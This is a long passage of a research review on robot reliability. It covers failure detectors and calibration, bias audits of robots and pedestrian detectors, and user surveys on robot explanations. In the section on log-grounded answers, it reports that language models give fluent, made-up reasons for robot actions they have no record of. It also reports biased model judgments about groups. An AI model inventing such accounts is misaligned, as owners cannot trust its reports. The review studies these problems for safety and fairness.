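A confidence figure that updates during a task could warn people before something breaks. The simplest is the probability the model gives to each movement, but it can mislead after a mistake. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration improved until about halfway through a task and then levelled off or got worse. By the end, the model could still give a high probability to the next movement of a robot that had already failed. For example, it may give a high probability to lowering the arm over a shelf even though the vase the robot was meant to put there is on the floor.

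To correct this, *CalVLA* (2026) trains the model on the outcomes of its attempts, which changes the probabilities themselves. Most other researchers leave the model unchanged and add a separate failure detector.

*SAFE* (2025) describes one of the most widely used designs, a small neural network that takes the robot model's internal state as input and produces a failure score at each moment. It was tested on a real arm with 13 tasks, including closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, using 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.87 on tasks it had trained on and 0.64 on three tasks held back from training. Signals based on the robot model's own movement probabilities scored between 0.46 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

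*SAFE* uses a version of conformal prediction to turn scores into alarms. It records scores from successful attempts and uses them to set a threshold at each moment that should keep false alarms below a chosen rate. The method places no limit on missed failures. On new tasks, successful attempts set off more alarms than the chosen rate allowed in three of five benchmarks. The guarantee described above did not hold because the new tasks did not resemble the ones used for calibration.

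A detector that stays within its limit on false alarms can still raise mostly false alarms in a home. Suppose it catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. If half of the attempts fail, as in the test of *SAFE* on a real robot arm, 100 attempts would produce 30 correct alarms and 5 false ones. If the robot succeeds 95% of the time, 100 attempts would produce about 3 correct alarms and 9 or 10 false ones, and the detector would miss 2 failures. An owner who checked every alarm would usually find nothing wrong, and could reasonably start to ignore them.

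Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested what happens when the surroundings change. They added distracting objects, altered the background and reworded instructions, then included examples of such changes when training and calibrating the detector. They report F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right, averaged over a range of alarm thresholds:

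| Real robot running | Original detector | Detector with varied examples | Always predict failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The varied examples helped with both robot models, but with π0 the detector still scored below a rule that raises an alarm every time. That rule scores well partly because most attempts failed and F1 doesn't count successful attempts that correctly raise no alarm. Even so, the detector made many errors, whether missed failures or false alarms. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee, and that performance may drop again under changes their examples don't cover.

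The timing of an alarm matters as well as its accuracy. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes detectors that find visible mistakes in camera images, which can react only after a mistake, from those that use the robot model's internal state or planned movements before it acts. The second kind could prevent an accident, but the paper argues that the usual way of training them is flawed. Engineers label a whole failed attempt as a failure, including the part where the robot was doing well, so the detector is poorly trained to recognize the start of a failure. Some of its alarms then come too early and others too late.

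Ma and colleagues instead labelled the moment when simulated attempts went wrong. To reduce the labelling, they first trained a detector on signs that need no labels, such as a frozen arm, wild movements or plans that keep changing. People then labelled only the attempts the detector was least certain about. This improved the accuracy and timing of alarms for three robot models, though only on one set of ten simulated tasks.

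Averaging a robot's uncertainty over time can hide signs that it is about to fail. In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot may be uncertain only briefly, just as things start to go wrong. If its uncertainty is 0.1 for 195 moments and 0.9 for 5, the average is 0.12, which looks harmless. They instead use the highest value from a short moving window and give more weight to jerky movement.

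Detectors that look for unstable behaviour can miss failures in which a robot smoothly does the wrong thing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore combines two checks in a monitor called Sentinel. One compares each new plan with the previous one, and the other uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. The second check can catch a robot that is smoothly putting a vase in the wrong place.

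Many of these methods take extra computing time, which is a problem when a robot has to react quickly. In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a signal of uncertainty that takes almost none. Flow-matching models start with random numbers and refine them in several steps into a movement. The numbers follow a straight path to the final movement when the model is certain and a bent path when it is uncertain. In their tests, the amount of bending matched or beat methods that needed extra training or repeated sampling. However, the path bends both when several movements are reasonable, as when the gripper could close now or slightly later, and when the situation is unfamiliar, as after a collision. The amount of bending alone does not distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty.

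### Judging competence before a task

A warning is most convenient before the robot touches anything, but the robot has the least evidence then. On simulated tasks, the confidence estimates in Huang and colleagues' study had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.082 before the first movement and 0.067 halfway through. Always reporting the average success rate scored 0.094, so the early estimates were only slightly better.

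Other researchers test whether a robot can tell which kinds of task it is bad at. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains several copies of a robot model and estimates uncertainty for the first camera view of each task. It then tests whether tasks with higher uncertainty have lower success rates, and repeats the test with reworded instructions. It measures this with a rank correlation, which is −1 if success rates always fall as uncertainty rises. This is a useful check, but ranking tasks is easier than predicting the outcome of individual attempts. A robot could correctly rank towel-folding as harder than cup-carrying and still be unable to predict which towels it will fold properly.

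Training several copies of a model takes a lot of compute. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) examines whether a single trained model's uncertainty can be estimated instead from how well its training examples cover the current situation. This estimate is meant to capture uncertainty due to lack of knowledge rather than noise. It is evaluated partly by how much results improve when uncertain cases are referred to a stronger supervisor. The paper also reports that, in an evaluation by Römer and colleagues, a score based on several copies tracked task success more closely than six alternatives did.

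The robot could also start the task and put off its judgement until just before the risky part. Zollo and Zemel illustrate this with a simulated robot putting a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule would stop the robot if its confidence was unusually low for that stage of the task and its gripper was close to an object. In one attempt, the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over. In another, confidence started low but recovered before the robot got near the bottle, and the attempt succeeded. The rule also made mistakes, and in one case it would have stopped a successful attempt. Zollo and Zemel present it only as an illustration.

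### Confidence in words and measured reliability

Zollo and Zemel note that current vision-language-action models lack the flexible text interface of a chatbot, so we can't expect to learn how sure they are simply by asking. If a robot does say "I'm fairly sure", the words probably come from a separate language model, which may have no access to the signals that predict a bad grip.

Ren and colleagues tested two ways of getting a language model to state its uncertainty in words. When they asked it to label its choice "Certain" or "Uncertain", the results were good at some success levels, but users could not set the error rate. When they asked it to list all the plausible options, it did worse than every other method that asked for help. Conformal prediction, which used the same model's probabilities, did better than either overall.

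More recent evidence comes from software agents rather than robots. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence that it had succeeded.

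Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but their ability to tell successes from failures had not improved consistently. It rose on the customer service tasks but showed no clear gain on the general tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The ratings also came after the task, which would be too late to keep a robot from breaking a vase.

Mistakes in the tests can distort these findings. In the customer service benchmark, 24 of the original 50 tasks had errors such as wrong answer keys, so a model that was confident and right could look overconfident. Calibration scores improved when Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks.

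They recommend that organisations measure reliability directly and use the results to decide where to deploy an agent. They measured, among other things, whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, using five runs, and whether it copes with reworded instructions. Both remained weak points for many models. They also argue that requirements should be stricter when nobody reviews the agent's work, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

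Such measurements could plausibly inform users better than an agent's own statements, though Rabanser and colleagues do not test this. On Huang and colleagues' real robot, the success rates of 96% for the cup, 81% for the duck and 50% for the towel predicted outcomes at least as well as the robot's running confidence. An owner can also easily act on these rates, for example by letting the robot carry cups but folding towels by hand.

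A success rate measured in a laboratory may not hold in a cluttered home. Small tests also leave a wide margin of error. If a robot succeeds in 48 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. And because the rate is the same for every attempt at a task, the owner can't use it to tell when a particular cup is slipping. Only a signal from the robot during the attempt could show that, and on real robots such signals have worked best on tasks the detector had been trained on.

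## Audits of bias in robots

Tests of a robot's confidence usually average over all its attempts, so they can't show whether its mistakes affect some people more than others. Researchers check for this with audits, in which they give a robot or one of its components the same job with people from different groups and compare the results. Most audits test either choosing between people or detecting them.

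### Choosing between people

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, audited a simulated robot arm that chose objects using CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to text. In each trial, the arm faced two blocks, each covered with a photograph of a different person's face, and then received a command such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". The researchers ran 1.3 million trials using 62 commands and 597 photographs of people who had stated their own race and sex.

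The arm packed blocks with men's faces in about 50% of runs and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. The largest gap, 11.7 percentage points, was between Asian men and Black women. For some commands, the arm's choices also matched specific stereotypes. It chose Black men about 10% more often when told to pack the "criminal block" than when told to pack the "person block", and Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor block". It chose women of every race less often for "doctor block".

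None of these commands has a right answer, because a photograph of a face doesn't show whether someone is a doctor or a criminal. Hundt and colleagues therefore counted a trial as correct only if the arm did nothing, which it did in 33% of trials. Better calibration would not solve this, because if there is no criminal in the scene, any confidence above zero is too high.

The researchers found statistically significant gaps between 27 of the 28 pairs of groups. But with so many trials, even gaps of less than one percentage point were significant, so the size of the gaps is more informative than their number. The audit covered only one robot program, in simulation, and used pictures on blocks rather than people.

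Later audits tested language models, which many robots use to plan. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) gave two models unfinished sentences about a robot's decision, such as how far to stand from "a German person". They then varied the description of the person and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to a fixed set of endings, such as "close", "moderate" and "far".

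| Robot's judgement | GPT-3.5: examples of groups affected | Mistral 7B: examples of groups affected |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust in a co-worker | Blind and paralysed people | Black and nonspeaking people |
| Dirty office | People with ADHD, children, teenagers | Black people |
| High security risk | Iraqi people | Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people |
| Low priority for rescue | White and able-bodied people | White and able-bodied people |

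The rescue results mostly favoured disadvantaged groups, so the models' biases did not all run in one direction. The biases also depended on wording. "Gypsy" and "Romani" refer to the same group, and many Romani people consider "Gypsy" a slur. Both models were more likely to expect a dirty office from a "Gypsy" person than from a "Romani" person, a difference that an audit using only "Romani" would have missed.

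GPT-3.5 gave most groups almost no chance of having a dirty office, but when it predicted one, its probability was at least 80%. A robot that asked for help only when the model's confidence was low would not have asked in those cases. The audit is also limited because no robot moved, and its results apply only if a person's characteristics are included in the model's input, for example because the person mentioned them or a camera system inferred them.

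More recent audits have used newer models but are narrower. In *Encoding Inequity*, Korpan (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to describe itself as a caregiving robot for people with 138 different labels, such as "person with dementia". The descriptions were less positive for disability labels (average sentiment score 0.125) than for age labels (0.153). This is weak evidence about care itself, because a robot for a baby should differ from one for an adult, and a less positive description doesn't necessarily lead to worse treatment.

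Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, tested a decision with a clearer downside for the person chosen. A simulated robot had to deliver a document about staff leave to one of two equally distant human resources offices. One belonged to Tom, described as 25 and Asian, and the other to Mary, described as 55 and American. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1) consistently chose Mary, so she got all the extra work.

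Because Tom and Mary differed in age, sex and background, the test can't show which of these mattered, and a single pair of people is weak evidence about groups in general. When Liu and colleagues randomly altered these details before the model received them, the choices became more even, which suggests that the details had influenced them. Hiding the details is a possible remedy, but the researchers warn that it can make decisions worse when a characteristic is relevant, as in some medical tasks.

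The older results may not apply to robots that use current models. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites comparisons in which newer language models showed less gender bias than earlier ones, though they still showed some.

### Detecting pedestrians and faces

Audits of detection are easier to interpret because there is a right answer. The software either finds a person who is in the picture or misses them. The most consistent finding is that it misses children more often than adults. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found this for all 24 of the leading methods. Differences between the sexes were not statistically significant.

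*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with eight newer detectors and 8,311 street images. Two people labelled the pedestrians' age and sex, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows three of the detectors and the average of all eight.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
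| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| Average of eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

CSP had the smallest gap of the eight detectors, but it missed nearly twice as many children as Cascade RCNN. A company that published only the gap could make a worse detector look better, so people also need the error rate for each group.

By day, the detectors missed just over 17% of men and of women, but at night they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women.

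The evidence on skin tone is mixed. The eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed an average of 30.2% of lighter-skinned people and 29.7% of darker-skinned people, and three of them missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. An earlier study found lower accuracy for darker-skinned people in low light. These results suggest that the gap depends on the detector and the images, so a maker would have to test its own system instead of citing a general figure.

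*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people who were side-on to the camera, had straight elbows or stood with their legs together. Missing side-on pedestrians is especially dangerous because they are often crossing the road. Hidden legs and feet reduced detection more than a hidden head or upper body. The study did not compare demographic groups.

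Robots that talk to people often need to find faces as well as bodies. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of faces in 16,256 images and found that face detection was notably worse for Black people. A social robot with this problem might fail to greet some visitors or turn towards them when they speak.

### Why confidence does not reveal bias

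Suppose a robot's detector finds 98% of the 900 people in one group and 80% of the 100 people in another. It finds 882 + 80 = 962 of the 1,000 people, or 96.2%. If the robot reports 96% confidence for everyone, that figure is right on average, but 2 points too low for the first group and 16 points too high for the second. The second group makes up a tenth of the people but accounts for 20 of the 38 misses, and users can't tell this from the robot's reported confidence.

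A real detector normally gives a confidence score only to the people it finds, so the 20 people it missed in the second group would have no score. Someone watching the robot's screen would see 80 outlined people, perhaps all with high scores, and no sign of the other 20. Somebody has to mark every person in the test images by hand to discover the misses.

A system can also be more confident about the group on which it is less accurate. In one test in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a detector performed better on people with darker skin but was more confident in its correct detections of people with lighter skin. Anyone who used its confidence to judge which group it served better would have chosen the wrong group.

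Audit results also depend on the confidence cut-off, the score below which engineers usually discard detections to avoid acting on guesses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that ALFNet, one of their eight detectors, missed 7% of pedestrians with no cut-off and 61% with a cut-off of 0.75. For Cascade R-CNN, the figures were 1% and 11%. The results of an audit at one cut-off therefore may not apply to a robot that uses a different one.

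### How bias enters

*Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) traces bias to the data, the learned model, how people deploy the robot and wider social conditions. The clearest evidence is for training data. Moussi and colleagues left one ethnic group at a time out of a face detector's training, and the disparity between groups increased most when they left out Black people.

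Labels can introduce bias even when every group is well represented. CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the internet, so if captions use "doctor" more often for men, the model can learn to associate the word with men. Removing labels for sex or race may not prevent bias. Londoño and colleagues point out that a robot trained on people's walking paths could learn patterns related to gender even if its data doesn't include anyone's gender.

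Another source of bias is the objective, the score that engineers train the software to improve. In the example above, suppose a change to the detector raises its success rate from 98% to 99% for the larger group but lowers it from 80% to 75% for the smaller one. The detector would then find 9 more people in the larger group and 5 fewer in the smaller one. The overall rate would rise from 96.2% to 96.6%, so training that rewards only the overall rate would favour the change.

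Hardware may also suit some bodies better than others. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children partly because children take up less of the image. Azeem and colleagues mention airport scanners that wrongly flag transgender people's bodies as possible threats. Similarly, a robot with microphones at the height of a standing adult's mouth might pick up a wheelchair user's voice less clearly.

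Bias can also depend on where a robot works. Three of the four image collections that Li and colleagues used came from European cities and included so few darker-skinned people that the researchers didn't compare skin tones in them. Good results on those collections would be weak evidence that a robot would do well in a more diverse city. Azeem and colleagues cite research on delivery and disaster-response robots, whose planned routes can reproduce a city's segregation by age and race, so a robot could detect everyone equally well and still serve some neighbourhoods worse.

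Small biases compound across a robot's components. If three independent steps each work 98% of the time for one group and 95% for another, all three succeed about 94% of the time for the first group and 86% for the second. Audits of single components can therefore understate the difference that people experience.

### What a robot or its maker could disclose

The most direct way to disclose bias is a table of error rates by group. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, recommends testing performance by demographic group where this is lawful and appropriate, and reporting fairness measures. One common measure, equal opportunity, compares how often a system correctly identifies positive cases in each group. In the two-group example, the difference is 18 percentage points (98% − 80%).

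To produce such a table, a maker needs labelled tests with enough people from each group. If a detector finds 80 of 100 people, its true detection rate could be between about 71% and 87%. Measuring the rate to within about 3 points would take nearly 700 people. Li and colleagues had labels for 19,524 adults but only 591 children, about 70 of them in night images. Cascade RCNN missed 34% of the children at night, but with so few children, the true rate could be between about 24% and 45%.

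The table may also need to cover combinations of characteristics and conditions. In Hundt and colleagues' audit, the arm packed pictures of Black women less often than pictures of White women or Black men. Separate figures for race and sex would not have shown this. But each extra division leaves fewer people in each group.

If a maker can't measure error rates reliably, it can at least state who the robot was tested on, which requires only an accurate count of the participants and the conditions. *Small but Fair! Fairness for Multimodal Human-Human and Robot-Human Mental Wellbeing Coaching* (Cheong, Spitale and Gunes, 2024) describes a dataset of 26 people who talked to a robot wellbeing coach, 5 of whom were not White. In a group of 5, one person can change the error rate by 20 percentage points. Stating who took part would make clear to new users that nobody has good evidence of how well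 the robot works for people like them.

Warnings about a model help only if they reach the people who build and use the robot. OpenAI published a model card, a document accompanying CLIP, that put any deployed use of the model outside its intended scope. Hundt and colleagues examined several robotics papers that used CLIP and found that only one mentioned possible unchecked bias, in an appendix. Someone who bought a robot based on the other papers might never learn of OpenAI's warning.

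A warning about the specific case, such as "I may not understand you reliably," would be more useful to the people affected. To give it only to people in a group with a high error rate, the robot has to know who belongs to that group, which may require guessing each person's race, sex or disability. Hundt and colleagues argue that even correct guesses can do harm, because others can use them to target people, and that wrong guesses can misgender or otherwise misdescribe people.

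The guesses would also make the warning unreliable. Suppose the robot in the two-group example correctly classifies 80% of the people it detects in the second group but misclassifies 5% of those it detects in the first. It would give 64 correct warnings and about 44 mistaken ones. The 20 people it failed to detect, who are the ones in danger, would get no warning.

A robot can avoid some of these problems by basing its warnings on surrounding conditions instead of people's identity. For example, it can measure darkness and warn everyone nearby that it detects people less well at night. It could also let users tell it about a speech impairment or another need. That might suit a home robot, but a delivery robot can't ask every bystander before it passes.

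A robot that hands a decision to a person needs a reliable trigger for doing so and someone with the time and authority to decide. Low confidence is a poor trigger, since a biased system may be confident or may not have detected the person affected. When the robot has to choose between people, the type of request can be the trigger instead. Hundt and colleagues suggest that a robot told to pick out a criminal by appearance might stop and refuse. In the office that Liu and colleagues simulated, the robot could ask a manager who should receive a document.

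Handovers to human staff can create new inequalities. If a reception robot hands over 2% of visitors from one group and 20% from another, visitors from the second group will wait for staff ten times as often. The staff may also be biased. A robot maker that relies on handovers would therefore need to measure how often they happen for each group, how long people wait and whether the final decisions are fairer.

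## Surveys of what people want to know about a robot's decisions

Engineers and auditors choose what to measure about a robot, but the people who live or work with it may have other questions. One recent study collected questions people would ask a household robot, and another examined which facts about a robot's performance help people judge it.

### Questions for a household robot

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people recruited online. Each person watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework, such as folding clothes or cooking shrimp, and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each video or report, they wrote questions they would want the robot to answer and rated each question's importance from 1 to 5. The first author sorted the questions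 into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person re-sorted a sample of 96 questions and agreed with the first author on 79% of them.

| Category | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| The robot's performance | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
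| Why it did something | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| State of the home | 8.1% | "Are there any foods that have expired?" |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
| How it knew something | 6.4% | "How do you know if an item is dishwasher friendly?" |
| Beliefs and feelings | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
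| How it decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
| Technical details | 2.7% | "How do you see the objects around you?" |

Why-questions, the main focus of research on explainable robots, made up less than a tenth of all questions and ranked second to last in importance, with an average rating of 3.58. Only questions about the robot's beliefs and feelings rated lower, at 3.53. People gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.01, to questions about potential problems, such as how the robot would handle a difficult situation and how it makes sure it is acting correctly. Questions about how the robot knew something followed closely, at about 3.95.

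The gap between the top and bottom categories is only about half a point, and participants' typical ratings differed by slightly more. Participants also rated only their own questions, so the 4.01 comes only from people who asked about potential problems.

Very few people asked directly how confident the robot was. Such questions belong to a leftover group of 14 in the performance category. More often, people asked indirectly, either whether the task had been difficult (46 questions) or whether the robot had made sure of something (43), such as that the smoke alarm worked before the robot started cooking. A confidence percentage would not answer this last kind of question, which is about a specific check.

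None of the 12 categories or the subcategories that Wachowiak and colleagues name concerns bias or fairness. They grouped rare questions under "other", so a few of those may have mentioned it. This is weak evidence that people don't care about bias, because the scenarios gave them little reason to think of it. Most of the videos showed a robot working alone or handing someone an object, and none let viewers compare how it treated different people. An owner at home can't make that comparison either, so someone whose robot often mishears them can't tell whether it mishears everyone or mainly people with their accent.

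The questions also depended on what people had already seen. People asked about details of what the robot did in 36% of questions after the written reports but 16% after the videos, which had already shown many of those details. An owner who comes home to a finished job may therefore want a different account from one who watched the robot work.

People's questions also differed with their experience with robots. The 76 people who rated their experience as low devoted 23.3% of their questions to details of what the robot did and 9.8% to the state of the home, compared with 15.7% and 3.1% for the 24 more experienced people. The experienced group devoted larger shares of its questions to potential problems (by 4.6 percentage points) and to how the robot made decisions (by 3.5 points). These differences are best treated as a lead for further research, because the experienced group was small and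 no significance test was reported for them. If they hold up, a robot that waits for questions will tell beginners less about how it can fail, because beginners are less likely to ask about it.

People who liked robots more rated their questions as more important. Attitudes and experience together explained only 14% of the variation in people's average ratings, so a robot could not predict much about an owner's needs from a short questionnaire.

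The videos came from companies' and laboratories' own demonstrations, which rarely show a robot failing, though a few of the written reports included failures such as a broken plate. People who live with a robot for months and see it drop things might ask about failure more often. Surprise in general seems to prompt questions. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), 33 students and academics judged scenarios in which a household robot did something unexpected. Each extra point of surprise multiplied their odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, which would raise a 50% chance to about 77%.

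### Success rates and descriptions of failure

Developers of robot foundation models usually publish task success rates and less often describe how their robots fail. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people without robotics training interpret both kinds of information when a robot is about to try something they have never seen it do.

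They studied four kinds of information. The examples below are for a robot that has to move a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door.

| | Robot's estimate for this task | Record on a similar task (a can of soup) |
|---|---|---|
| **Success** | It expects to succeed 1 time in 5 | It succeeded 4 times in 5 |
| **Failure** | It may try to pick up the wrong object | It grasped the can but then stopped |

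The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed checks. Each remaining participant judged 16 kitchen tasks, such as stacking cups or closing an oven door. Each task came with a different combination of four kinds of information, from none to all four, so everyone saw all 16 combinations. For each task, participants first saw the request, a picture of the robot and any information provided, and rated statements such as "I trust the robot to do the task on its own." They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the video at random, with the chance of showing a success matching the robot's real success rate on that task.

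Every kind of information made people feel better equipped to judge the robot, and success rates had a noticeably larger effect than descriptions of failure. When the robot's success rates were high, people were also more comfortable with it doing a task in their home and trusted it more to work alone. Descriptions of failure did not increase comfort, and the amount of information people received explained only about 1% of the variation in their answers. This is reasonable, since learning that a robot may drop a pan lid should prepare people for it without reassuring them.

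After all 16 tasks, 84% of participants agreed that the success rate on a similar task was useful, and 79% agreed that the robot's estimate of its own success was useful. For descriptions of failure, 71% found those from similar tasks useful, and 63% found the robot's own predictions useful. The researchers had expected participants to find the robot's success estimate most useful, but participants did not clearly rate it above the other information.

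Participants were split over whether to believe a robot's estimates. In the written responses, 31 comments expressed a preference for real data and 30 for estimates. Some participants applied thresholds, and one said that an estimate below 70% "felt iffy". Nineteen said the value of past data depended on how similar the tasks were.

When asked what else would help, 38 people wanted more of the same kinds of information. Others wanted to know about the robot's strength, senses and speed, or how it copes with changed surroundings. Several asked about aspects of failure that a success rate doesn't measure, including how bad a failure could be (7 people) and whether the robot could recover (5). Thirteen wanted the robot's actual record on the exact task, and eight wanted to watch it try repeatedly. The researchers sorted these answers under 18 labels, none of them about bias or fairness.

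The severity of possible failures deserves more attention than those seven mentions suggest. In the glassware example, whether an 80% success rate was good enough depended on the cost of a breakage, so an owner needs to know both. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers report the worst failures as well as the most common ones.

They also asked 14 people in the lobby of a university building, where a real robot arm repeatedly put soup cans on a shelf and sometimes dropped them. Most found all four kinds of information useful, with no significant differences between the four. Their concerns were more concrete than the online group's. They asked how much space the robot needed and whether it might damage something or hurt someone, and one worried about a can landing on a ceramic floor. Because the group was small and each visit took only five to ten minutes, the researchers can't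 say how much of the difference came from seeing a real robot.

### What nurses and older people ask for

People who work alongside a robot have less time for questions than survey participants do. In *Co-designing Explainable Robots*, Gebellí, Ros and colleagues (2024) worked with staff at a geriatric unit in Spain on a robot that patrols patients' rooms and sends an alarm to nurses' phones when it detects someone on the floor. The researchers began with a robot they controlled remotely, so that staff could try out ideas before the system was finished.

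A typical problem was a false alarm about a patient sitting in a chair. The planned alert showed the robot's picture with the relevant area marked, along with the reason for the alarm and a simplified confidence level on a colour scale. In trials, nurses confirmed that the picture helped them decide whether to act on the alarm or dismiss it. They stressed that they needed to see the location clearly, and wanted different sounds for different alarms so they could tell what had happened without unlocking the phone.

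Managers were generally interested in explanations after the event, for example to trace an incident, while nurses preferred a robot that performed better, even if it explained less. Gebellí and colleagues also found that staff could not always predict what would help them. Nurses thought a delivery robot would be useful until they tried one. Most patients could not reach the items, and instructing the robot and waiting for it took nurses longer than carrying the items themselves.

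Some people want guidance on how to interact with the robot. In *Situated Participatory Design* (2023), a study with older adults in a care facility, one resident thought the robot was "marvelous" but felt "inadequate" to deal with it, and wanted it to give "instructions". A confidence figure alone would not have met that need, though this is only one person's view.

### Answers grounded in records

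Many of these questions have factual answers, which a robot can give only if it has kept the relevant records. To answer "What temperature did you cook the food at?", it needs a log of its actions and settings. To answer "Are there any foods that have expired?", it needs a record of what it saw in the fridge. Wachowiak and colleagues add that questions about abilities require a list of what the robot can do or a model that predicts it, and that questions about performance require a record of how well the robot usually performs. To answer questions about its confidence, the robot would similarly need to save its confidence figures as it works.

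A language model can write a fluent answer without any of this. Suppose an owner asks why the robot threw away the milk, and the robot has no record of its reason. The model may reply that the milk was past its date, because that is a common reason. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that such answers may have nothing to do with what the robot did. The owner could not easily tell, since the invented reason sounds as plausible as a true one.

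The usual remedy is to make the model work from the logs:

1. During the task, the robot saves its instructions, plan, sensor readings and errors, with the time of each.
2. When someone asks a question, software searches for the entries that bear on it.
3. The language model receives those entries along with the question and turns them into a short answer.

The second step is difficult because people rarely use the words that appear in a log. In a follow-up, *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026), Wachowiak's team attached each log entry to a step in the robot's plan and compared ways of matching 180 questions to the right steps. A language model had an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. A method that needs less computation, which compares the meanings of texts numerically, scored 0.62, and a search by keywords and sentence structure scored 0.02.

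Giving a language model all of a robot's logs does not make its explanations reliable. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HEXAR* with a home-assistance robot that could move between rooms, speak, ask people for help and recommend pizza. They set up 20 situations that might call for an explanation, such as a blocked route or a robot still plugged into its charger, so they knew the true cause of each. They then compared three systems on 180 questions each, ranging from "What happened?" to "Why did it take you so long?"

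| System | Gave the true cause | Included a false statement | Gave the true cause with nothing false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model reads all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% |
| A separate explainer for each part of the robot, with all their answers merged | 92% | 32% | 67% |
| HEXAR: the same explainers, but only the relevant one answers | 97% | 7% | 93% |

HEXAR first checks whether any step of the plan failed and, if so, uses the explainer for that part of the robot. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question. When the robot failed to bring coffee because it was charging, HEXAR gave only that reason. The merged system gave the same reason but added the false claim that the robot's plan had been wrong. Language models seem to make more mistakes when they are given irrelevant information.

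Three of the researchers graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. They had also designed the explainers and chosen the situations, so HEXAR may do worse on problems nobody anticipated. Even if it said something false in only 7% of its answers, a robot that answered ten such questions a day would do so about five times a week.

This approach also depends on a robot with separate parts that keep their own logs. A vision-language-action model has no such parts, so its logs can show what it saw and did, but not why. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose a substitute in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They observe a system's behavior and train a decision tree to imitate it. To explain an action, they give a language model the branch of the tree that leads to it. For example, the branch may show that the system checked for unexplored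 rooms and ignored visible rubble, which suggests that it was exploring.

In tests on simple computer games, giving the model a tree that imitates the original system led to fewer invented facts than giving it examples of past behaviour, and helped people predict the system's next action. However, because the tree is only an imitation, its reasons can be plausible but differ from the system's real ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that people without specialist knowledge struggled to spot invented facts, so a robot's maker can't rely on users to catch them.

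Logs are least helpful for answering the questions people rated most important. For example, a robot asked "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" may never have dropped one. A truthful answer would have to come from tests or a simulation, and sometimes the robot would have to say "I don't know". Logs are also of little help with questions about bias, because one household's logs cover too few people to reveal a difference between groups. The robot would need audit results from its maker.

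### Wanting information and using it well

People who call information useful may not be able to judge how useful it is. In the study by Sheidlower and colleagues, the most popular kind of information was the success rate on a similar task. But the robot succeeded with the soup can four times in five and with the tea bottle, which was supposed to be similar, only once in five. Across all 16 tasks, the rate for the similar task differed from the task's own rate by an average of 30 percentage points. Someone who instead assumed the overall average of 66% for every task would have been off by only about 19 points. Each rate comes from 5 to 12 attempts, so chance accounts for some of these gaps, but a participant who relied on the similar task would often have been misled.

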